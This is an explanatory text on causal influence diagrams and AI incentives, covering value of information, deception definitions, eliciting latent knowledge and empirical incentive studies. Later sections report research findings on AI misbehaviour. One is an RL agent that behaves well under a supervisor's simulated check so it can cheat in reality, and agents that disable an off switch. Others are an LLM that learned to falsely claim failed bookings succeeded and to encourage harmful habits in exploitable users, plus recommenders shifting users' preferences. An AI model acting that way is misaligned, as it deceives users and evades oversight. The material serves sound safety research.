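The completeness proof for the single-decision test relies on models in which the system has to match a hidden coin. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, by van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), shows why this approach fails with two decisions. Suppose the system sees the coin at an early decision and can pass the result to a late decision, where it has to report it. If the system also sees the coin at the late decision, it can report the result whatever it did earlier. Seeing the coin at the early decision then has no value in this model, even if it has value in another model with the same diagram.

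They solve this by giving the late decision a task of its own, as in the following card game. Two cards lie face down, and each is equally likely to be red or black. A coin flip selects one of them. At the early decision, the system turns up a card. At the late decision, it sees the result of the coin flip and the upturned card, then names a card and its colour. It gets one point for the right colour and one for naming the card selected by the coin flip.

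If the system sees the coin before turning up a card, it always scores 2. If it doesn't, it turns up the wrong card half the time, and the best it can do then is name the right card and guess its colour, which scores 1.5 on average. Without seeing the coin early, it therefore averages 1.75 overall, so seeing the coin early is worth 0.25. The full proof repeats this construction for every decision the information has to pass through.

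### Soluble diagrams

A system that forgets can also send messages to itself. In an example from Carey and colleagues, a system sees how a coin landed and makes a first decision, which we can think of as writing down 0 or 1. Later it sees only this note and has to name the side that came up. If it writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, it is always right. Without the note it would be right half the time, so the note is worth 0.5.

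But we cannot work out the best response to a note of 1 unless we know which code the system used. The loan reviewer's second step had the same problem, because a doubtful tone identifies English applicants only if the summaries use it to mark them.

In a soluble diagram, this problem does not arise, because we can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules the earlier decisions followed. To test for solubility, we give each decision Dᵢ an extra parent Πᵢ, which represents its policy. The diagram is soluble if we can put the decisions in an order D₁, …, Dₙ such that, for every i,

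{Πⱼ : j < i} ⊥ U(Dᵢ) | {Dᵢ} ∪ Pa(Dᵢ)

In words, once we know a decision and what it observes, the policies for earlier decisions tell us nothing more about the utility that the decision can affect. The coin example fails because of this path:

policy for the note → note ← coin → utility

The note is a collider, and observing it at the later decision opens the path. If the system also remembered the coin, the path would be blocked and the diagram would be soluble.

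A system's diagram is always soluble if the system remembers all its decisions and observations, or forgets only what it no longer needs. For example, a noughts-and-crosses program can forget the order of the moves because the board shows everything that matters. We can solve a soluble diagram backwards, starting with the last decision. If the university in University 2 remembers whether it asked the question, its diagram is soluble, so we can find its best admissions policy first and then work out what the question is worth.

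For soluble diagrams, van Merwijk and colleagues prove that a repeated deletion procedure gives a complete test for value of information. We delete an information link if its observation is non-requisite, then check the remaining links again, because deleting one link can make another non-requisite. We continue until we can delete no more, and the order of the deletions does not affect the final diagram. A chance variable that a decision observes can have positive value of information for that decision if and only if its link remains. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved in 2000 that the deleted links have no value. Van Merwijk and colleagues add the proof that every remaining link from a chance variable has value in at least one model.

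They apply the test to a system that receives a suggested action from a person before each of its own actions. The test removes none of the links, so each suggestion can be worth observing, because it may carry information about the reward that the system lacks. As with the warehouse robot and its stop command, this gives the system a reason to consider the suggestion, but not necessarily a reason to obey it.

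The theorem covers only value of information. Van Merwijk and colleagues leave response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives to future work. When there are several decisions, a designer can therefore use their test to check whether race could be worth observing, but not whether the best decisions must respond to it.

### When a system forgets something useful

The theorem also excludes links from remembered decisions. Suppose a driver parks in one of two bays in the morning and must return to it in the evening. The graphical test keeps the link from the morning decision to the evening one, because the choice of bay affects whether the driver finds the car. But a driver who always parks in the first bay does not need to remember anything, so the link has no value in any model. Remembering the bay does have value if only one bay, chosen at random, is free each morning.

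In 2020, Lee and Bareinboim published a test for insoluble diagrams that can identify worthless observations and worthless memories of past decisions. Whether it finds all of them was still an open question in 2024, when Carey and colleagues proved part of the answer. They show that every observation in a diagram can have value in some model if the diagram meets three conditions:

- Every decision has a directed path to utility.
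- Every observation is d-connected to utility, given the decision that uses it and that decision's other observations.
- The decisions' policies meet a more technical condition. Among other things, any decision that the system remembers must itself have used a chance observation.

The driver who can always choose the first bay fails the third condition, while the driver who must take whichever bay is free meets it. The conditions must hold for every decision and observation in the diagram, so the theorem does not apply if even a single link fails them. An auditor may therefore get no definite answer from the graph for some systems that forget.

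The proof also had to handle cases where an intermediate decision can compute the answer and pass it on in a single bit, so that a later decision no longer needs the original observation. Carey and colleagues prevent this by giving the hidden variable more possible values than the intermediate decision can convey. How much a forgetful system gains from an observation therefore depends partly on how much information its earlier decisions can pass to later ones.

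### Making memory a decision

In all these diagrams, the analyst decides what the system remembers. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) let the system decide, and remembering uses up some of its resources. They start from a structural causal influence model and add limits on the available actions, such as a budget. They also allow open inputs, which are variables without a function or a probability distribution. An open input can take its value from another model, so analysts can combine small models into larger ones.

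A structural causal decision process repeats such a model each period. Some variables at the end of one period become inputs for the next, and a discount variable sets the weight of later utility. Modellers therefore don't need to draw new nodes for every round of feedback between a system and its users.

The standard model of a system that acts repeatedly without seeing the whole state is the partially observable Markov decision process. Analysts usually assume that such a system keeps all the relevant information from its past observations. Benthall and Lujan drop this assumption, and doing so suits a firm that has to pay for data storage. In one example, a consumer whose income partly depends on a hidden trend keeps a running estimate of that trend. The consumer chooses the typical size of the error in this memory, r, and pays 1/r, so halving the error doubles the cost.

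An analyst can solve the later part of a model first if it meets a condition similar to solubility. The variables that join the two parts must be d-separated from the later part's utilities, given the later part's decisions and observations. Suppose each part has 1,000 possible policies and one variable with 10 possible values joins them. Searching every combination means checking 1,000,000 pairs of policies. Solving the later part first, once for each value, takes about 10 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 checks.

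So far the framework covers only one agent, and the paper gives no graphical tests for incentives. An analyst could use the framework to model a lender that pays to keep records of its applicants' ethnicity, but would have to solve the model to find out whether the records are worth the cost.

### Several agents

An ordinary influence diagram has no strategic interaction because only one agent makes decisions (*Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, 2025). In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2003), Koller and Milch assigned each decision and utility node to a particular agent. Hammond and colleagues developed this into structural causal games, which add functions and noise variables so that we can also ask counterfactual questions.

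With several agents, the best policy for each may depend on what the others do. Analysts therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one for each agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A game can have several equilibria, and the agents' incentives can differ between them.

Suppose two agents, a writer and a reader, choose the note and the final answer in the coin example, and both score 1 if the reader names the right side of the coin. In one equilibrium, the writer writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the reader answers accordingly, and they always score 1. In another, the writer always writes 0 and the reader always says "tails", so they score 0.5 on average. Neither can do better by changing policy alone, because the reader ignores the note and the note contains no information. A single agent that chose both policies would pick the better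 pair. With two agents, we also have to know which equilibrium they will reach, because the writer has reason to respond to the coin in the first but not in the second.

Information can even make an agent worse off. Suppose Ada and Ben each get 0.1 of enjoyment from betting on a coin, and the loser pays the winner 1. If neither can see the coin, both are willing to bet, and each gains 0.1 on average. If Ben knows that Ada can see it, he will refuse, because she would bet only when she was going to win. Ada's gain falls to 0, so the value of this information to her is −0.1. A single decision-maker can always ignore an unhelpful observation, but Ada cannot convince Ben that she will ignore the coin.

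Applicants to University 2 can also act strategically. Suppose the university asks for their gender and one woman in ten is willing to lie to get in, while everyone else tells the truth. Among 100 applicants to department B, the 20 men and 8 of the 80 women say they are men. The university still does best to admit everyone who says they are a man, and it earns 0.45 per applicant before the cost of asking. The question is now worth 0.15 instead of 0.2, and it would be worth nothing if every woman were willing to lie.

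### When does an agent deceive another?

Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues (2023) use structural causal games to define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. One agent deceives another about a statement if three conditions hold:

- The first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision.
- The second agent believes the statement, which is false.
- The first agent does not believe the statement.

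"Honesty Is the Best Policy: Defining and Mitigating AI Deception" defines belief through behaviour, so that the definition can apply to AI systems. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false.

A woman who gets into University 2 by telling it that she is a man deceives the university, because all three conditions hold. She intended to cause her admission, since telling the truth would have been just as good for her if the university had been certain to admit her anyway. The university believes that she is a man, since it admits her as it would a man and would have rejected her had it seen that she was a woman. That belief is false, and she does not share it.

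Now suppose the university does not ask about gender, and a woman applies to department A because she wants to study its subject. The university admits her because it assumes that applicants to A are men, so it again has a false belief. But she would have applied to A even if B had been certain to admit her. She did not choose A in order to get in, so by this definition she does not deceive the university.

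The definition does not settle whether deception is wrong. Many people would think the first woman was entitled to lie to a university that discriminates against women.

### Can training make a system honest?

Developers may want an AI system to tell them things they cannot observe themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to state the problem precisely.

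An answer is defined as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it is the value the agent considers most likely. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report may make an honest call that is not truthful. A developer can reward correct answers when the truth is known, but usually cannot reward honest answers, because that would require inspecting the system's beliefs.

One of the paper's examples is a system that judges whether code is correct. An engineer also judges the code, and the system scores 1 if its answer matches the engineer's and 0 otherwise. The paper proves two results about such systems when they are "robustly capable", meaning that they find an optimal policy in every situation the theorem considers.

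In the first result, the engineer makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. The system then scores higher by repeating those mistakes than by giving its own best judgement. Every robustly capable system is therefore dishonest in these cases. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator.

The second result applies even if the engineer makes no mistakes during training. Suppose the training examples contain only obvious bugs, but the engineer would miss some subtle ones later. A system could learn to say whether the code is correct, or it could learn to say what the engineer would conclude. Both policies give the same answers and get full marks in training, but they differ on the subtle bugs. A training method that does not distinguish between systems that perform equally well in training may produce either, so it cannot guarantee an honest system.

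These results assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that each question is about the value of one of those variables, and that the system has correct information about its own observations. The first result also assumes, among other things, that the system's answer does not change anything else that affects its score, so the result does not apply to the system whose bankruptcy prediction could cause the bankruptcy.

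Under that last assumption, an evaluation simulator can be dishonest without deceiving the engineer who evaluates it. Its answer cannot affect what the engineer concludes, so the system only repeats a mistake the engineer would have made anyway. The system could still deceive someone else who relied on the answer.

The paper's theorems do not fully support its title. The second result shows that a dishonest system is possible, but not how likely training is to produce one. It also does not cover training methods that distinguish between systems with equally good behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on using interpretability, which studies the internal workings of AI systems, to provide feedback during training. Such feedback could favour an honest system over an evaluation simulator, but only if interpretability tools can identify what the system believes.

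## Do trained systems act on the incentives a diagram shows?

The theorems on honesty and incentives cover only systems that find an optimal policy. We worked out by hand that the recommender's best policy is to polarise users for clicks, but a real recommender follows whatever policy its training produced, which may not be optimal. Everitt and colleagues conceded in their 2019 paper that the assumption of perfect rationality is "almost always unrealistic".

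### What else has to be true

To predict that a trained recommender will polarise its users, we need three premises besides a correct diagram:

- *Capability.* The system must be able to work out which posts polarise which users, and have enough data and training to do so.
- *Training that rewards the behaviour.* The learning algorithm must give the system credit for polarising users. If polarisation brings in clicks next week, but the algorithm adjusts the system only by today's clicks, the system gets no credit.
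- *A learned goal that matches the objective.* In situations that did not occur in training, the system must still choose as if it were maximising clicks.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish some of these premises in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, an incentive to memorise the test set is present for a classifier because doing so would improve its test score, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test set out of training.

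A diagram of the environment shows only which incentives can be present. Whether training reveals them depends on the learning algorithm, which the diagram usually leaves out.

### Must a trained system pursue its reward?

One objection to the whole method is that training need not produce a system that pursues its reward. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number the algorithm uses to adjust the system, making actions followed by high rewards more likely. This may produce only a set of habits. A recommender that has learned to show angry posts to a certain type of user may have no goal involving clicks, and might keep showing those posts even if they stopped getting clicks. Different goals can also fit the same training record, as in Friedl and colleagues' example of the code checker.

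Everitt and colleagues reply that systems behave more rationally as they become more intelligent, so describing rational behaviour gives a clue to what they strive towards. A more modest reply is that training strengthens whatever raises the reward, so optimal behaviour shows the direction in which training pushes the system. If a recommender happens to show polarising posts and they earn more clicks, training will make it show more of them, whether or not it has a goal.

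The modest reply is more convincing, but it supports narrower predictions. It applies to situations like those in training, and it requires us to know which effects of an action the algorithm gives credit for.

### The same rewards, different algorithms

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares four learning algorithms that were given the same task and rewards but learned three different policies. The agent first chooses whether to do a job in a simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of what it chose. In the simulation, completing the job earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. A supervisor checks each real job by running the agent's policy in the simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent loses 3.

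The table shows what the agents learned in every one of 100 training runs. The average rewards follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
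| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the job | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the job would average 1.8. Only evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well in the simulation to get away with cheating in reality. This algorithm tries whole policies and favours those that score well, so everything that affects the score, including the supervisor's checks, affects which policy it finds.

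The other three algorithms estimate what an action is worth from a formula of this kind:

value of an action = reward now + γ × value of the next action

As before, γ gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning uses the best available next action, as though nobody would interfere with it. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the agent's own policy selects, again ignoring any interference. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually took place, so it learns that real jobs end in an abort and avoids them, but it does not learn to behave well when the supervisor is checking.

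The agents had ten million steps to learn a task with three situations, so lack of skill does not explain these differences. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning, if it keeps trying every action in every situation, converges on the best policy for a world without the supervisor's interference. They therefore draw a diagram of what each algorithm optimises, which can differ from a diagram of the real environment. Q-learning's diagram rules out an incentive to get round the supervisor. An auditor who had only a correct diagram of the environment would have predicted the behaviour of evolution strategies but been wrong about the other three algorithms.

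Ignoring interference is not always safer. In another task, the agent can disable its off switch, and in a third it can drink whisky, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later actions random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

Krueger and colleagues show that changing the training method can reveal an incentive even if the reward stays the same. In their simplest test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward but takes a whole point off the next one. The developers want a myopic agent, so they train it only on the current reward, which should teach it to defect.

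With an ordinary learning algorithm, agents almost never cooperated. Adding population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst fifth of a group of agents with copies of the best fifth, often led them to learn to cooperate, especially in large populations. One reason is that agents that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefit when their scores were compared. Q-learning without this selection also kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. It tended to repeat its last choice, so its estimates of the value of cooperating included part of the benefit of having cooperated the step before.

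Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news recommender, which Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender predict clicks more accurately and change users' interests faster and further. The better predictions might explain part of that change, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, population-based training changed users' interests less than ordinary training, and above 60% it changed them more. This fits the capability premise, since only the more accurate recommenders seem to have responded to the incentive. But the simulation has some drift in users' interests built in, so the experiment shows how a training method can add to that drift, not whether real readers' interests would drift.

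### Measuring how much influence adds

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared two recommenders for simulated users. One learned to maximise engagement over a series of recommendations, while the other, a myopic recommender, maximised only immediate engagement. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, and a recommender could get more engagement from them. This gave only the long-term recommender a training incentive to move users towards those tastes.

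Carroll and colleagues scored the items users chose in three ways:

| Preferences used to score the items | Long-term recommender | Myopic recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 7.49 | 5.71 |
| Those users started with | −0.08 | 1.99 |
| Those users would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.01 |

The long-term recommender got about 30% more engagement, but by their original preferences, users got almost nothing out of what it showed them.

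The last row is close to the nested counterfactual that defines an instrumental control incentive. It keeps the items the same and replaces users' preferences with those they would have had under a different policy. On this measure, changed preferences account for 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58 points of the long-term recommender's engagement and 5.71 − 2.01 = 3.70 points of the myopic one's. The myopic recommender had no training incentive to change preferences, so its 3.70 is a side effect. The much larger figure for the long-term recommender is evidence that it learned to act on the incentive. (Adding the two alternative scores to the long-term objective lowered engagement to 5.28 but raised the score by original preferences to 6.21.)

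Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a set-up in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and they note that not all real settings will be like this. The experiment therefore shows how far a system can go in acting on its incentive under such conditions, but not how common those conditions are.

### Language models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a general-purpose language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and judged its replies. Williams and colleagues trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, generated new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process. The model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings:

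- *Booking.* A user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails, which the user cannot see. Users rated the model badly when it mentioned the error. It learned to say that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- *Advice.* A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gives better ratings later after going ahead. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
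- *Therapy.* A user wants to return to a harmful habit and likes replies that support this. The model learned to encourage it.
- *Politics.* A user reveals a political opinion in a question. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

Williams and colleagues did not draw influence diagrams, but we can draw them for the first two settings:

reply → what the user believes about the booking → rating

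reply → what the user does → rating

Both diagrams admit an instrumental control incentive on the middle variable, and the model learned to influence that variable. In the therapy setting, some users already want encouragement, so a reply can get a good rating without changing the user, and the relevant question is whether the model responds to the type of user.

To test this, Williams and colleagues changed the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model saw background information suggesting, for example, that a user was gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice.

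That is striking because the gain is so small. Suppose the 2% of users who are exploitable rate encouragement 1 and proper advice −1, and everyone else does the reverse. A model that cannot tell users apart does best by giving everyone proper advice, for an average rating of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. A model that can tell them apart averages 1. The value of information about the user's type is therefore only 0.04, which a designer reading a diagram might easily dismiss.

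The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original model on standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), so these tests would not have revealed the problem either. A good score on a general test is weak evidence that a model is not acting on an incentive that concerns a few users.

The model could discover better-rated replies only through random variation in its own answers, and its safety training worked against the harmful ones. It still learned harmful replies within a few rounds, as did Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which blocked one way of getting a good rating but left an incentive to find others. The booking assistant stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking instead.

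The results are less informative about the model's goal. When the model reasoned in a private scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, but such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training pushes a model towards whatever earns good ratings, but it doesn't show that the model's goal is to earn them.

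The study by Williams and colleagues also doesn't show how real users would affect training, because the researchers designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable. They argue that even a small minority of users who give exploitable feedback would be enough to cause harmful behaviour. The study doesn't test slow influence either, such as a recommender changing opinions over months. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm.

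For sensitive attributes, the closest comparison is the loan reviewer in the MONA experiments, which hid nationality in its summaries only when later rewards gave it credit for doing so. This tests an incentive more cleanly, because the same model behaved differently once the researchers cut a particular path. But nationality determined every label in that experiment, so a hidden proxy could raise the model's reward far more than it would for a typical lender's model.

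### Do language models pursue the goals they are given?

Many language model agents receive their goal in a prompt. We can draw a diagram with that goal as the utility, but the model may not pursue it fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available capabilities and resources to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

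goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score with the model's capabilities − random score)

A model's goal-directedness is 1 if it makes full use of its capabilities, even if these are poor, and 0 if it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and making full use of the model's ability to measure blocks would raise the average to 16.2 cm. If the model's towers average 15.9 cm, its goal-directedness is (15.9 − 15) / (16.2 − 15) = 0.75.

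In the actual task, the model chose from three to five blocks. Its measurements were off by about 10%, but it could repeat them to get a better estimate. To measure its capability, the researchers separately asked it to estimate a single block's height, and used its errors there to simulate the towers it could have built. Other tasks tested planning and carrying out a plan despite distractions.

The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models commonly took too few measurements, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat.

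Only the height of the tower counted, so a model lost nothing by measuring again, and an optimal agent would have kept measuring until it was confident of its choice. A value of information analysis based on a diagram and the assumption of optimal behaviour would therefore have overestimated how much information these models gathered.

But the models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's responses. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The study also tests whether a model pursues a goal stated in a prompt, not whether training taught it to act on an incentive.

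*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that an agent that consistently fails may lack the ability rather than the goal. The agent tested coped well with changes that left a task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. A diagram that showed only the assigned goal would leave out the effect of those cues.

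*Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes directly measuring how agents respond to incentives. Its measures include a gaming rate and incentive elasticity, which concerns how much an agent's behaviour changes when its incentives change. Its main principle is that an incentive has to enter the agent's decision problem, so a promised bonus that cannot affect anything the agent does or receives has an elasticity of zero.

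The accompanying experiment had 240 runs, with two language models and 60 tasks. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy for allocating resources, such as a larger model or more computation, raised the success rate on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. However, an agent with more resources may succeed more often because it is more capable, whether or not it responds to any incentive. A test of incentives would have to keep the agent's resources the same and change only what it gains from success. The experiment also doesn't compare behaviour with the predictions of an influence diagram.

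### What can behaviour alone reveal?

Suppose that all the premises hold, and that we have watched a system choose optimally for years. We may still be unable to predict what it will do when circumstances change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, which we can call the tablet and the injection. It wants as many patients as possible to recover, and it knows exactly how well each treatment works in the current population:

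| Patients | Share of all patients | Recover with the tablet | Recover with the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy blood pressure | 2 in 5 | All | Half |
| Other patients | 3 in 5 | One third | One third |

Suppose that everybody also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Nothing changes for the two in five who already had healthy blood pressure. For the other three in five, nobody has seen how the treatments work once their blood pressure is healthy, so the system could predict any recovery rate for them. Its predicted recovery rate for all patients could therefore be anywhere between 40% and 100% with the tablet, and between 20% and 80% with the injection.

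If the system expects 80% of patients to recover with the tablet and 20% with the injection, it will choose the tablet. If it expects 40% to recover with the tablet and 80% with the injection, it will choose the injection. Both sets of beliefs fit everything we have seen the system do, so we cannot predict from its past behaviour which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when past behaviour is enough to rule out a decision. In this example, we can rule out a treatment if its highest possible recovery rate is below the other's lowest. Suppose instead that 90% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, and that 80% of these recovered with the tablet and 40% with the injection. With the new drug, at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of all patients would recover with the tablet and at most 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 46% with the injection, so we can rule out the injection. Predictions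 from behaviour are safer when the new circumstances were already common in training.

This result assumes that the system chooses optimally given its beliefs and is right about the effects of its decisions in the original environment. A system that doesn't meet both conditions may be even harder to predict.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that we cannot infer from behaviour alone whether an AI system regards its decisions as fair or harmful. They see this as a reason to study and design the models of the world that AI systems use. The two universities with identical admissions records show why such knowledge helps. Suppose that men's preference shifts from department A to department B, so that they make up 20% of the applicants to A and 80% of the applicants to B. University 1 would continue to admit everybody who applies to A, while University 2 would switch to admitting everybody who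 applies to B. An auditor could predict this difference from the universities' objectives, but not from the old records alone.

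## What follows if the diagram is right, and what if it is wrong?

If University 1's diagram is correct, an auditor can conclude without any admissions records that gender has no value of information. This holds regardless of how many places each department has or how differently men and women choose departments. University 2's diagram does not settle whether gender has value of information.

A correct diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it cannot confirm one or measure its strength. The hiring diagram of Ashurst and colleagues is consistent with an introduced gap of 0 under one loss and 0.588 under another. Everitt and colleagues accept that their results do not help to compare the strength of different incentives. If a recommender's diagram admits incentives to influence both political opinions and taste in music, the designers need data to find out which incentive is stronger.

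### How often is a permitted incentive real?

In *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (1995), Meek proved that d-connected variables are almost always dependent. Everitt and colleagues suggested extending this result to incentives.

The chain race → high school → result shows how it works. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of two racial groups that attend a good school, and let b₁ and b₀ be the pass rates at good schools and at other schools. The difference between the groups' pass rates is

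(m₁ − m₂)(b₁ − b₀)

Race and result are independent only if this product is zero, so either the groups attend good schools at the same rate or the schools have the same pass rate. Meek shows that any independence the graph does not imply holds only if the probabilities solve a polynomial equation of this sort. The solutions take up no volume among the possible probabilities, just as a line takes up no area in a square, so if we draw the probabilities from any smooth distribution, the chance of hitting a solution is zero.

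Value of information requires more than dependence, and how often it occurs varies with the range of possible utilities. Suppose one decision always earns 0, while the other earns g₁ if a hidden coin lands heads and g₀ if it lands tails. We draw g₁ and g₀ independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The second decision's utility almost certainly depends on the coin, since g₁ and g₀ are almost never equal. But seeing the coin before deciding is useful only if one of them is positive and the other negative, which happens half the time. If we draw them between −0.2 and 1 instead, this happens 28% of the time.

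An instrumental control incentive is probably closer to Meek's case, because it requires only that two averages differ.

Training a policy can also produce exactly the parameter values that a random draw would almost never hit. Ashurst and colleagues point out that the usual completeness proof for d-separation lets us choose every node's probabilities freely, whereas an optimal predictor has to fit the rest of the model. In the car insurance example from Kusner and colleagues, the insurer's prices did not depend on race because its best formula subtracted exactly the effect of race on drivers' preference for red cars.

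Even where Meek's theorem applies, it shows only that an effect is not exactly zero. Meek thought the interesting problems in learning graphs from data came from variables that are almost independent, and the same seems true of incentives. An incentive worth a thousandth of a click still counts as an incentive, but few designers would change a system to remove it. In the random models of Ashurst and colleagues, most predictors that could have introduced a gap introduced almost none.

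### One missing arrow

Each missing arrow represents the assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another. The grade predictor's diagram has no arrow from gender to high school because Everitt and colleagues assume no such effect in their hypothetical cohort. The assumption would be false in a city with several selective girls' schools.

The table shows how the verdicts change if we add arrows to the original diagram. The last row adds a hidden common cause, family income.

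| Arrows added | Value of information for gender? | Response incentive on gender? | Value of information for race? | Response incentive on race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gender → high school | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gender → grade | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Income → high school, income → grade | No | No | Yes | Yes |

With an arrow from gender to high school, the path gender → high school → predicted grade remains in the minimal reduction, so the diagram admits a response incentive on gender. Suppose that 60% of girls and 50% of boys attend a good school, and that the best prediction is again 0.7 for applicants from good schools and 0.5 for everyone else. The average prediction is then 0.62 for girls and 0.60 for boys. Deleting gender from the inputs would not change these predictions, because the best predictor already uses only the school.

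The verdict about race changes in the last row, although neither new arrow starts or ends at race. High school is now a collider, because race and income both affect it. If one racial group has less access to good schools, a member of that group who attends one is more likely than its other students to come from a rich family, and family income also affects grades. Race therefore carries information about grades that the school does not.

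Adding an arrow between chance nodes, or from a chance node to a utility node, never blocks an open path, so it can only add to the incentives that a diagram admits. Leaving out such an arrow can therefore hide an incentive but can't create one. A designer who is unsure about one of these arrows can draw it, and any incentive that the diagram still rules out is absent whether or not the arrow belongs there. However, a diagram with nearly every possible arrow rules out very little. Information links are an exception, because adding one can remove an incentive. In the original diagram, race has no value of information because the predictor is given the high school.

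Everitt and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for several possible structures when the right one is uncertain. If the designer is unsure only whether certain arrows exist, checking the diagram that contains them all is enough, provided they don't form a cycle. If the direction of an arrow is uncertain, the designer has to check both versions.

### Where the arrows come from

The most certain arrows are usually those that engineers build into a system by choosing its inputs and objective. Even these can be wrong if an input contains more information than its label suggests, as when a postcode reveals race.

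Other arrows come from knowledge of the subject. An education researcher may know that race affects which schools people attend, and a psychologist may have views on whether posts change opinions. These arrows seem the least certain, and most conclusions about fairness and manipulation depend on them. The hardest claim to defend is often that two variables have no hidden common cause, since people can't rule out a cause they haven't thought of.

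Data can help rule out wrong diagrams. Meek describes algorithms that run a series of independence tests and discard every graph that conflicts with the results. These algorithms assume that the data contain no independence beyond those that the graph implies, and they cannot distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences. They can also miss an arrow when the effect is weak. With records of only 100 girls and 100 boys, a standard test at the 5% level would miss the difference in school attendance described above about seven times in ten. An analyst who took that result as proof of independence would leave out the arrow and wrongly conclude that the predictor has no response incentive on gender.

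### When correct arrows are not enough

An influence diagram has a fixed structure, even when the structure of the situation it models varies. Suppose some users let a recommender read their private messages and others refuse. A single diagram has to include the information link for everybody, with the value "hidden" for those who refuse, so it admits incentives that are absent for those users. Everitt and colleagues recommend decision trees or game trees for such cases because each type of user can have a separate branch, although the trees are less compact.

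The system's model of the world may also be wrong. Suppose polarised users used to click more but have since grown tired of political posts. A correct diagram no longer has an arrow from opinion to clicks, so it rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinion. A recommender trained on last year's data may still polarise users to increase clicks, even though this no longer works. Everitt and colleagues point to Gal and Pfeffer's networks of influence diagrams, a 2008 extension that has nodes for agents' beliefs.

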